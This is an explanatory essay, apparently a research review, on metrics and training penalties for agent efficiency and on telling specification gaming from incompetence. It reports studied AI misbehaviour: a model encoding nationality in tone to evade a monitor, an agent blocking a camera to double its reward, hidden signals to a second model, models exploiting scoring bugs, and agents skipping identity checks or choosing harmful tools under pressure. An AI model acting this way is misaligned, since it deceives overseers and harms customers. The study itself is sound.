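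Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $r_t$ is 1 if the agent completes task $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\bar t_{\text{fail}}$ is the average number of steps in failed runs, and $S$ is the agent's step limit. The first factor works much like SPL, and the second penalises agents that take a long time to fail. The best agent completed 41.4% of the tasks but had a WES of 15.6%.

The second factor doesn't account for how many tasks the agent failed, so an agent could complete 99 of 100 tasks in as few steps as a person, run into the step limit on the last one, and score zero. The score also depends on the limit. If an agent gives up after 40 steps on average, raising the limit from 50 to 100 triples its score, even if its behaviour stays the same.

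In the published results, an agent called InfantAgent completed 35.0% of the tasks and had a WES of 8.4%. One version of GPT-4o completed only 10.9% but had a WES of 8.5%. Few people would choose the GPT-4o agent based on these figures.

Abhyankar and colleagues also conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These numbers seem to come from dividing the best agent's success rate by its WES, once counting each action as a step and once counting a group of actions as one step if they need only one look at the screen. WES also penalises slow failures, so the ratios don't measure extra steps alone.

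*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) measures efficiency separately from success. It divides the number of steps an agent takes by the number in a human reference, then averages this ratio over successful tasks only. OpenAI's web agent Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the reference because it explored websites extensively. Other agents took about as many steps as the reference but were more likely to get stuck at dead ends. Readers also need the success rate, because an agent that completes only the easiest tasks can look efficient on this measure.

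When nobody knows the minimum number of steps a task needs, a benchmark can measure progress per step. *Odysseys* (2026), which uses long web tasks, divides the share of requirements the agent met by the number of steps it took. This can reward giving up early. An agent that meets 20% of the requirements in five steps scores 0.04 per step, while an agent that meets all of them in fifty steps scores 0.02.

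### Accuracy against cost

A benchmark can instead report success and cost separately. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argued for this because developers can raise an agent's accuracy by spending more on retries. They compared three published agents for writing short programs with a much simpler method, which called GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until a program passed the supplied tests. The simple method was about as accurate as the best published agent, and one of the three, LATS, cost more than fifty times as much as it did. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would have made LATS's elaborate design look more useful than it was.

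Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and look for the Pareto frontier, which is roughly the set of agents that no other agent beats on both. In a follow-up, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), they tested nine models on nine benchmarks. The most expensive model they tested was on the frontier for only one benchmark. On a set of scientific programming tasks, GPT-5 scored 30%, and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Users can decide from the plot whether three more points are worth about five times the price.

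Measuring tokens instead of dollars changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the measure was tokens, but in only one when it was dollars. Dollar cost matters to a company choosing an agent, but it is a poor basis for comparisons over time because prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release.

An agent can also waste time, though more reasoning doesn't always make it slower. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports that low and medium reasoning effort both scored 91.6% on OSWorld, but medium effort increased the average time per task from 127 to 250 seconds. In other cases, more reasoning made an agent faster because it needed fewer interactions. Something similar may explain why Astra's bill with the Provider Adapter fell as its reasoning effort rose.

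Averages can also hide changes in which tasks an agent solves. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that at higher effort, agents often fail some tasks they solved at lower effort, even when their overall success rate rises. Chance could account for some of these reversals.

Reporting both accuracy and cost can still give a false impression of precision. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined accuracy-cost frontiers from seven of the benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. For 27 of 35 steps from a cheaper agent to a more accurate one, the data weren't enough to show that the accuracy gain was real. On one set of software bugs, the leading agent cost $170.78 and a cheaper one $34.16. The leader scored 14.6 points higher, but that is a difference of only seven of the 48 shared tasks, which could be chance.

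### One number or two?

Suppose agent X completes 90% of an airline's date changes but takes eight calls when four would be enough. Agent Y completes only 50% and always takes four. A score like SPL gives X 0.45 and Y 0.50. Squaring the ratio of needed calls to calls made lowers X to 0.225 and leaves Y at 0.50. The airline would probably prefer X, because a few extra calls do much less harm than failing to change a customer's booking.

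Any combined score weights success against efficiency, and here the weighting doesn't match the airline's priorities. Reporting success and efficiency separately lets the airline apply its own weighting. A single number is more useful when the designers have a specific question, such as ARC Prize's question of how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game. A competition may also need one number to pick a winner.

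A benchmark that reports both accuracy and cost can still miss broken rules. Run D skips the identity check, so it takes three calls where run A takes four. SPL's formula would give both runs full marks, ARC-AGI-3's would score run D higher, and a plot of accuracy against cost would show run D as equally successful and cheaper. An airline that wants to reward efficiency therefore has to check each run for broken rules first and compare call counts only among the runs that pass.

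## What happens when waste is penalised in training?

Penalising waste during training changes what the agent learns to do, whereas penalising it in a benchmark changes only the score. The simplest penalty is a step penalty, a fixed deduction for every call. It can teach an agent to drop useless calls, but it can also teach the agent to stop trying if it often fails.

### When giving up pays better

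Suppose a task pays 1 for success and the trainer deducts 0.05 for each call. A careful strategy makes ten calls and succeeds 30% of the time. The agent could instead guess immediately, which takes no calls and succeeds 5% of the time. The average rewards are

$$V_{\text{careful}}=0.30-10\times0.05=-0.20,\qquad V_{\text{guess}}=0.05$$

The agent therefore learns to guess, even though it fails 95% of the time instead of 70%. Guessing gets a higher average reward whenever the penalty exceeds 0.025 per call. But if the careful strategy succeeded 80% of the time, its average reward at the original penalty would be 0.30, well above the reward for guessing. So a step penalty is riskiest early in training and on hard tasks, where careful work still fails often.

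Comparing attempts with each other can make this worse. GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of attempts and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails and steps aren't penalised, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. With a step penalty, the shortest failed attempt scores highest, so the model learns to give up sooner.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, ran into this problem when they trained models to answer questions with tools such as a search engine. They tried adding together two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for making few tool calls. The model raised its total reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

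### Paying for efficiency only after success

Their solution was to multiply the two rewards. In their method, OTC-PO, a wrong answer earns 0 however few calls the model makes. A correct answer earns a factor that depends on $m$, the number of calls in this attempt, and $n$, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question so far. When $n$ is above zero, the factor simplifies to

$$r=\sin\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right)$$

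If the best attempt took two calls, a correct answer earns 1 with two calls, 0.87 with four and 0.5 with ten.

On one set of search questions, OTC-PO reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's average number of tool calls from 3.28 to 1.04, with almost no change in accuracy (44.6% compared with 44.9%). But the same version of the method lowered a smaller model's accuracy on these questions from 40.3% to 35.5%. In a preliminary test on contest mathematics, where the tool ran code, accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%.

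A weakness of this design is that the standard depends on the model's own attempts. Suppose a question normally takes four searches, and the best correct attempt so far used four. Another correct attempt with four searches earns the full reward of 1. Then the model guesses the answer correctly without searching, so $n$ drops to 0. When $n$ is 0, Wang and colleagues use a different formula, $\cos(\pi m/(2m+c))$, where $c$ is 4 in their search experiments. A correct attempt with four searches now earns only 0.5. They kept the lowest count found across all of training, so a single lucky guess could permanently halve the reward for looking the answer up.

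Other researchers have had mixed results with this reward. *AdaTIR* (2026) compared OTC-PO with a method that accounts for each problem's difficulty, allowing each only one call, and found that OTC-PO consistently lost accuracy, including one drop of 14.2%. But *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims with visual tools, added the OTC efficiency term and improved accuracy on two benchmarks, by 4.2 and 5.1 points, while calls per question fell from 1.05 to 0.74. Perhaps most of the calls it dropped weren't helping. *Act Wisely* (2026) separates the two goals, so that a model first learns to solve the task and then to rely less on tools. It reports far fewer calls and higher accuracy.

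### How CARE-PO sets a price

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, tried to solve the problem of the moving standard. They first examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. A separate model judged which calls the agent could have deleted or merged with a neighbouring call. It found at least one such call in 82.8% of the runs, and judged 68.0% of all calls removable. Because the judge had the benefit of hindsight, it probably overstated what the agents could have avoided.

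The most common type of removable call returned nothing new, but repeated calls and missed evidence were associated with more wrong answers. In one run, a link to the table the agent needed appeared in six sets of search results, but the agent never opened it. Only five of its twenty calls advanced the task, and it reached the call limit without answering.

CARE-PO penalises calls relative to a reference budget $B$, which stays fixed throughout training. To set the budget for each task, a model reduces an existing successful run to its essential steps and counts them. It also lists the evidence the agent needs to find in those steps. A second prompt has a model check the budget and return it for revision if it looks too low. The 300 training tasks had budgets of three to five calls, while the original runs had used seven to twelve.

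The cost of a run is then

$$u=\frac{\text{calls}+\text{repeated calls}}{B}+(1-\text{Cov})$$

Cov is the share of the listed evidence that the run found, from 0 to 1. Each exact repeat counts twice, and missing all the evidence costs as much as spending one whole budget. The reward is

$$R=\big[\text{Correct}+(1-\text{Correct})\,b\,\text{Cov}\big]\times\big[1+\lambda\tanh(\gamma(1-u))\big]$$

The left bracket is the delivered value, which is 1 for a correct answer. A failed run gets partial credit, up to $b$, for the evidence it found. The right bracket is the efficiency factor. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5 when $\lambda=0.5$. The constant $\gamma$ sets how steeply the factor falls as the cost rises.

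Suppose the booking task had a budget of four calls and $\gamma$ were 1. Run A uses exactly four calls and gets a reward of 1. Run B makes 43 calls, 39 of them repeats. Counting each repeat twice, it uses $82/4=20.5$ times the budget and gets a reward of about 0.5. A run with only eight repeats would also get about 0.5, because the factor would already be near its minimum.

### Why every success outranks every failure

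A failed run has a value of at most $b$ and a factor of at most $1+\lambda$, so it can't earn more than $b(1+\lambda)$. A successful run has a value of 1 and a factor of at least $1-\lambda$. Every success therefore earns more than every failure if

$$b(1+\lambda)<1-\lambda,\qquad\text{or}\qquad b<\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the limit on $b$ is one third. Ye and colleagues set $b$ to at most 0.3, so a failure earns at most 0.45 and a success at least 0.5. A plain step penalty doesn't guarantee that a success earns more than a failure. If success earns 1 and each call costs 0.05, a successful run with thirty calls earns −0.5, while a run that gives up immediately earns 0.

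But this only ranks individual runs. Training favours the strategy with the higher average reward, and a strategy that fails more often can still come out ahead. Take any reward that multiplies success by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose a careful strategy succeeds 30% of the time but makes so many calls that its factor is 0.5, and a guess succeeds 15% of the time with a factor of 1.5. The averages are

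$$0.30\times0.5=0.15,\qquad 0.15\times1.5=0.225$$

The guess earns more reward although it succeeds half as often. With this range, a strategy that uses fewer resources can earn more reward than one that uses more if its success rate is over a third of the other's.

CARE-PO's penalty for missing evidence makes this much less likely. An agent that makes no calls finds no evidence, so its penalty is one budget and its factor is 1. The guess in the example would then earn 0.15. The careful strategy would also get partial credit for its failures. If they all found the full evidence, this credit would be $0.70\times0.3\times0.5=0.105$, bringing the strategy's total to 0.255. A guess that succeeded 28% of the time would still earn more. Some users would accept a success rate two percentage points lower to avoid all those calls, but an airline might not want an agent that guesses.

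The careful strategy also gets a factor near 0.5 only if it goes far over budget. If it stayed within budget, it would earn at least 0.30 and beat both guesses.

### Fewer calls, and sometimes fewer right answers

CARE-PO trains each model to respond to a tag in the prompt that asks for low or high effort. The efficiency factor is steeper for low effort, so an extra call near the budget costs more. The results on GAIA, given as success rates and average calls per question, were good:

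| Model | Before this training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

Before training, 15.6% of the 9B model's runs used all twenty permitted calls, and almost all of these ended in a wrong answer. With low effort, only 1.4% used all twenty. Fewer calls in the runs that had previously reached the limit accounted for 58.5% of the total reduction. The model also made 57.5% fewer calls on questions it had always answered correctly, so it wasn't just abandoning the hard ones.

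The judge classified 58% of the removed calls as repeats, 20% as calls that returned nothing new, and 21% as necessary.

This may explain why the 9B model lost accuracy on four other sets of questions, most of which need only two pieces of information and leave little to cut. On 2Wiki, for example, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with low effort and to 70.4% with high effort. The 4B and 27B models made fewer calls on these questions without a significant loss of accuracy. Ye and colleagues point out that the 9B model had cut its calls the most, to 23% of the original number with low effort.

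Simply telling the 9B model how many calls it could make slightly increased the number it made and reduced its success rate from 40.2% to 35.4%.

### The agent that stopped calling tools

When Ye and colleagues trained the 27B model with OTC-PO, it almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per run after training step 300. They therefore used an earlier version of the model for the comparison in the table. In a longer training run, the model again stopped making calls, and its success rate on the training tasks also fell.

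GRPO can make this kind of collapse hard to escape. If all eight attempts in a group fail without making a call, they all score 0, so none is above average and the model gets no signal to try searching. CARE-PO adds the original successful run to each group as a ninth member. If that run scores 0.55, the average rises to about 0.06. The eight failures are now below average and the successful run is above it, which moves the model back towards making calls.

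The 27B model trained with CARE-PO settled at about three calls per run in the longer test, and fewer than 1% of its runs made none. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show which part of the method prevented the collapse. When Ye and colleagues tested the 9B model without the penalty for missing evidence, it made slightly more calls (4.00 instead of 3.42) and was about as accurate. They report no similar test without the ninth run or with a moving budget. Their own reimplementation of OTC-PO didn't collapse on the two smaller models.

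### Penalising long reasoning

Tokens cost money too, so trainers often penalise long answers from reasoning models. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common form, which applies the penalty only to correct answers:

$$R=\begin{cases}1-\gamma\,\ell & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is now a small penalty per token. If the penalty is 0.0001 per token, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.9 after 1,000 tokens and 0.2 after 8,000. Beyond 10,000 tokens, it receives less than a wrong answer, unless the trainer limits the penalty.

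The same trade-off between strategies arises when waste is penalised. Suppose a hard problem needs 8,000 tokens for a 60% chance of success, while 1,000 tokens give a 15% chance. If the penalty reduces the reward for a correct answer to 0.2 for the long attempt and 0.9 for the short one, the long attempt earns $0.60\times0.2=0.12$ on average and the short one earns $0.15\times0.9=0.135$. Training therefore favours the short attempt, even though it usually fails. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that naively combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often makes models worse, and identifies a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem as one of two causes.

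Researchers have adjusted the penalty for length in many ways. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes methods that change the penalty as the model's accuracy changes, methods that are more lenient on long answers, and methods that limit the reward for shortening so that the model's reasoning doesn't collapse early in training. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) describes L1, which trains a model to keep to a length the user chooses, and ThinkPrune, which continues training under a token limit. It also notes that very little work compares how these methods change a model's behaviour.

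*Learning When to Stop* (2025) compared only the correct answers to the same question with one another. It centred the penalty on zero, so the group's total reward could rise only if accuracy rose. The penalty could still make the model shorten its reasoning and become less accurate, probably because training still favours the shortest correct attempt in each group and the comparison doesn't measure how often such short attempts fail.

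A model's explanations can also shrink without a length penalty. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a model rewarded only for giving the right label went from explanations of about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were practically empty. So when answers get shorter after training with a length penalty, the penalty may not be the cause.

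### Judging the steps instead of pricing them

A trainer can instead reward good steps, so that the agent learns which calls are worth making. Uesato and colleagues proposed this kind of process supervision for language models in 2022 to encourage sound reasoning, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. If the trainer adds up the step scores, a model can raise its total by taking extra steps, but the trainer can use judgments of steps in ways that don't reward this.

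Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed how far ahead training looks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for an action includes everything the agent earns afterwards, so an early step can pay off by making a later check easier to cheat. MONA gives each action only an immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

The approval score is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In the booking task, an overseer could approve the identity check because the date change requires it, and reject a second identical lookup. The agent gains nothing from a plan whose value the overseer can't see.

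In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. Training with MONA produced better code, though the measured reward was lower.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide each one from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It summarised a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with concern. The decisions of the model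 trained with MONA didn't depend on nationality.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, shows that a step penalty doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking. An agent in a gridworld earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole for twice the reward. The second box earns as much as the agent loses over 100 steps, so the penalty is far too small to discourage this. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

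*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirms the contrast in the data that the original team released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. But those results used approval scores that a program calculated from the intended behaviour. Heath replaced them with scores from a trained model, which is closer to what a company would have. The best such agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's tests used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had barely learned to do either the intended task or the cheat.

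MONA also has limits that more training wouldn't remove. It doesn't stop a cheat that takes a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected answer for each test. It requires approval that doesn't depend on real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how a second model's loan decisions turned out, the agent learned to send hidden signals to that model. They accept that MONA would probably miss a move as surprising as AlphaGo's Move 37, and they don't recommend it for current systems.

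*CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler kind of step judgment. When a model gets a maths or coding problem wrong, a teacher model finds the first mistake. Training then penalises everything from that point on and treats the correct part before it more favourably. This improved results by 7% over ordinary GRPO across twelve combinations of models and tasks. The correct part gets no positive credit, because Han and colleagues found that such credit would encourage the model to write longer answers.

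Locating the mistake is harder than judging the answer. In a test on 100 solutions, teachers that had a correct reference solution agreed with the verifier on 91 to 93. The two open models still placed the first mistake an average of three to four sentences away from where human experts did. With an incorrect reference solution, they agreed with the verifier on only 51 to 60 solutions.

CLIFF also doesn't address waste in successful runs, because it gives every part of a correct solution the same credit, as training on results alone does. A penalty for each looping action, like the one in DeLoop, is better suited to that problem.

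### Do tight budgets make agents break rules?

Training on the result alone gives runs A and D the same reward, so the agent gains nothing by skipping the identity check. Penalising calls changes this, because run D makes three calls instead of four. If the identity check isn't on the list of required evidence, CARE-PO's formula gives run D a reward of about 1.12, compared with 1 for run A. If the check is one of three items on the list, run D gets about 0.96, which is less than run A but still far more than a failed run could get.

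No published experiment seems to have compared how many rules agents break when trained with and without a penalty on calls. GAIA can't measure this because its questions come with no policy to follow. CARE-PO removed necessary calls, which is a reason to suspect a problem, but agents needed those calls to find an answer rather than to follow a rule.

Some experiments put agents under pressure without retraining them. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) lists tight step budgets and deadlines among the causes of skipped safety checks. In its preliminary test, travel-planning agents broke more constraints when runs exceeded fifty steps or when tools returned errors. This shows that long and difficult runs make agents less reliable, but the test didn't tighten the budget. The main experiments create direct conflicts, such as banning flights when the traveller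 can meet a deadline only by flying. Refusing is the right response to some of these tasks, so the experiments test whether an agent will accept failure.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It gives agents a safe tool and a harmful one that would both complete the task, and warns them about the harmful one. It then adds pressure, including shortages of time and resources. All four models in the summary of main results chose the harmful tool more often under high pressure than without pressure, and every type of pressure had some effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79.0% of cases under pressure.

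However, the safe tool in these tests always returns an error, so an agent that follows the rules can't finish the task. The agent in run D could have made the identity check and still changed the booking. The results show that shortages make agents more willing to cause harm when the permitted route fails, but not whether an agent would skip a working check to save one call.

Agents can also manage budgets badly without breaking any rules. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into reusable tools that are cheap to run, and many ran out before they finished. Some did much better when the program let them continue, but running out of budget was only part of the problem, because the tools still generally performed worse than the underlying model did directly.

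An airline that wants to penalise calls could also multiply the reward by 0 whenever a run breaks a rule, as Cao and colleagues do in their evaluation. Run D would then get no reward, but the airline would need a reliable judge, since training would also reinforce any violation the judge missed. Alternatively, the airline could exempt the required identity check from the penalty. Runs A and D would then both incur the penalty for three calls, so skipping the check would not change the reward.

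## Is an inefficient success a form of specification gaming?

An inefficient success usually isn't specification gaming. Specification gaming means missing the intended outcome, and in run B the agent did change the date as the airline wanted, after forty lookups. Run D, which skips the identity check, fits the definition better. However, people can argue about what the airline intended. If it intended a quick and efficient change of date, run B didn't achieve the intended outcome either, and every inefficient success would then count as specification gaming.

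### What the formal definition adds

Skalse and colleagues avoid the word "intended" by comparing two reward functions, a proxy and the true reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward that an agent earns by following policy $\pi$. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

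In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score but makes the real result worse. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie isn't enough. Outcome grading gives the same score to an agent that always does run A and an agent that always does run B. The airline is worse off with the second agent, but that agent's score is no higher, so this comparison alone doesn't make the score hackable.

A score can therefore leave something out and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. A plan that scores higher than another is then at least as good for the owner, because a clean kitchen can make up for only one dirty room. This no longer holds if the owner rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 and cleaning the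 other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

The airline can reason about calls in the same way. Suppose a changed date is worth 1, each call costs 0.01, and the program allows at most fifty calls. Even the most wasteful success is then worth 0.5, and no failure is worth more than 0. If every policy led to the same run each time, ignoring the cost of calls would be safe. But agents succeed only some of the time:

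| Policy | Calls per run | Success rate | Outcome score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 4 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Thorough | 43 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The thorough policy gets a higher score but a lower true reward, so outcome grading is hackable after all. In this sense, extra calls are reward hacking if they slightly raise the success rate by using resources that the score doesn't measure. Forty identical lookups normally don't raise the success rate at all, so they are waste rather than reward hacking.

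*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking differently, by setting a threshold. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. It is hackable if the policy that is best according to the proxy does worse than the reference on the true reward:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}})<J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

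*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. Suppose the thorough policy is the best one according to the outcome score. With a true reward of 0.52, the policy is an improvement and doesn't count as hacking if the airline's human staff average 0.40, but it does count if they average 0.80. This makes sense for a company deciding whether to replace its staff, but it means that the same wasteful agent can count as a reward hacker at one airline but not at another.

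### Would a better score change the behaviour?

A more practical way to separate gaming from incompetence is to imagine a score that measures everything the airline cares about, including the cost of calls, other customers' privacy and the identity check. If the agent would behave the same way under that score, it is probably incompetent. If it would behave differently, the original score encouraged the behaviour, or at least did not discourage it.

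Run D looks like gaming on this test. The agent could have made the identity check with one call, and presumably would if its score depended on it. Run E looks like incompetence, since the agent doesn't know that it has finished, and still wouldn't know if each extra check lowered its score. Run C could be either. If opening strangers' bookings were penalised, an agent that had guessed references only because there was no penalty would ask the customer instead, but an agent that didn't realise it could ask would keep guessing.

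There is some evidence about run B. When Ye and colleagues told the 9-billion-parameter model they studied how many calls it could make, it didn't make fewer. The instruction told the model what they wanted without changing the reward. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI testing organisation METR, provides a comparison. In METR's tests, several models exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. When METR asked, the models showed that they knew users wouldn't want this and disavowed cheating, so they hadn't misunderstood the task.

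How the evaluator changes the score matters, because retraining an agent with a better score also gives it new skills. If a loop disappears after retraining, the agent may simply have been unable to avoid it before. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced looping by penalising each looping action in training, but this doesn't show that the agent had been gaming the score.

The question is harder when an agent learned its habits in training that didn't penalize waste. Suppose a company trains an agent on final results alone, and an airline then uses it and pays for every call. The agent still makes forty lookups. It would do so however the airline scored it, so relative to the airline's score this is incompetence. But the agent might never have picked up the habit if the training score had included the cost of calls, so relative to the training score it may be specification gaming. The airline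 can't solve the problem by changing its own score and has to retrain the agent or choose another one.

Even in training, the lookups were neither penalized nor rewarded, since run B scored no higher than run A. In Coast Runners, by contrast, circling increased the boat's reward. People often call both cases a badly specified reward, but an agent has a reason to seek out the circling and only lacks a reason to avoid the lookups.

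### Why Move 37 wasn't gaming

An opposing view is that an agent that finds an unforeseen route is being ingenious, and that designers who call it gaming are blaming the agent for their own oversight. The best example is AlphaGo's Move 37. It would also persist under a complete score, because winning within the rules of Go is more or less everything its designers wanted. The test must therefore also distinguish behaviour that persists because it does well on the complete score, which is ingenuity, from behaviour that persists although it does badly, which is incompetence.

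So surprise doesn't separate ingenuity from gaming. What matters is whether the designers would still be happy with the result once they understood how the agent got it. There isn't always one answer. For example, a passenger and an airline might disagree about the policy loophole that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 found, and settling that would require choosing between them.

The same action can also be welcome in one job and cheating in another. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how often agents cheat, gives the example of an agent that looks up an existing proof. Someone who just wants the theorem proved may welcome this, but an interviewer assessing the agent's mathematical ability would not. Hamin and Edelman faced a similar problem with the hacking puzzles in Cybench. They found three cases of GPT-5 and one of o3 using solutions from the internet, which would save time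 if a security engineer did it at work.

This is also why efficiency is a poor indicator of whether an agent is gaming a task. In one CheatBench task, the agent has to find the two prime factors of a 52-bit number without running any code, and may submit up to fifty guesses. Writing a short program would be the quickest method, but it counts as cheating, while submitting fifty hopeless guesses does not. In the booking example, run D is likewise one call shorter than run A, and run B, the slowest run that finishes, breaks no rule.

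### The same loop, with different causes

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides several hard cases for the test. The study converted the AI Safety Gridworlds to text, so a language model receives each small room as a grid of characters. The prompts described the available actions but not the goal or the rewards, and each episode lasted at most fifty steps. As in the original gridworlds, an observed reward is the score, and a hidden reward measures what the designers want.

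In the boat race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow and back off. In one episode it wrote that it had been moving back and forth, then kept doing so. Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed proper laps.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |

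GPT-5-mini's loop, which Çağatan and Zhao call an exploit, earned less than half as much as sailing laps on the score it was supposedly exploiting. The model already had a reason to sail laps and didn't act on it, and a complete score would only have given it one more, so the loop counts as incompetence on the test. The Instruct model seems to have failed partly because it misunderstood the goal and partly because it lacked ability. It did much better once it knew the goal, but still much worse than the Thinking model, which had to infer the goal.

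When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the observed reward, the same loop appeared for a different reason. Before training, these models scored close to the minimum on both rewards. Afterwards, the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters moved back and forth over one arrow, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Training on the hidden reward would have given this loop almost no reward, so in this case the observed reward was responsible. However, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned at least as much observed reward legitimately. The smaller models found the loop first, and none of the attempts compared during training contained a full lap, so there was no better behavior to reinforce.

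Another room contains a shortcut that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The four larger models more likely didn't understand the penalty than gamed it, even though GPT-5-mini's observed reward of 28.09 and hidden reward of 13.39 look like gaming. All four took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, whereas an agent taking advantage of the supervisor's absence would avoid the shortcut when the supervisor was watching.

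In a third room, the observed and hidden rewards are the same, so the score measures everything the designers want. The agent has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into water, which ends the episode. It loses 1 point per step. The smaller models learned to walk straight into the water, because ending the episode at once loses fewer points than wandering around for fifty steps. This is the same problem with step penalties, and an agent that hasn't yet found a good strategy can learn a bad one even when the score is complete.

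Misunderstanding can also make an agent look well behaved. In a room that tests whether an agent lets people shut it down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a very high hidden reward because it mistook the shutdown square for a collectible object and walked into it.

### When admitting failure earns nothing

Persistent retrying and gaming often have the same cause, which is that most scores reward success and give nothing for an honest report of failure. Suppose success earns 1 and an honest report of failure earns $h$. One more try costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and if it fails the agent can still report failure. Trying again is better than stopping if

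$$p(1-h)>c$$

Now suppose the agent can cheat instead, and the cheat earns 1 if nobody notices it, which happens with probability $u$, and 0 otherwise. Cheating is better than admitting failure if

$$u>h$$

Under outcome grading, the reward for an honest report ($h$) and the penalty per try ($c$) are both 0, so an agent can raise its expected reward by trying again if it has any chance of success, or by cheating if it has any chance of going unnoticed. If an honest report earned 0.6, cheating would raise the expected reward only if it went unnoticed more than 60% of the time. If each try also carried a penalty of 0.01, the agent would give up once its chance of success fell below 2.5%, compared with 1% if an honest report earned nothing.

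Setting $h$, the reward for admitting failure, too high would also cause a problem, because an airline's agent would honestly report failure after hardly trying. Suppose success earns 1, and an attempt takes ten calls, each with a penalty of 0.01, and succeeds 20% of the time. If admitting failure earns nothing, the attempt is worth making because its expected reward of 0.2 exceeds the total penalty of 0.1. If admitting failure earns 0.6, the attempt adds only $0.2\times0.4=0.08$ in expected reward, which is less than the penalty, so the agent does better by giving up immediately.

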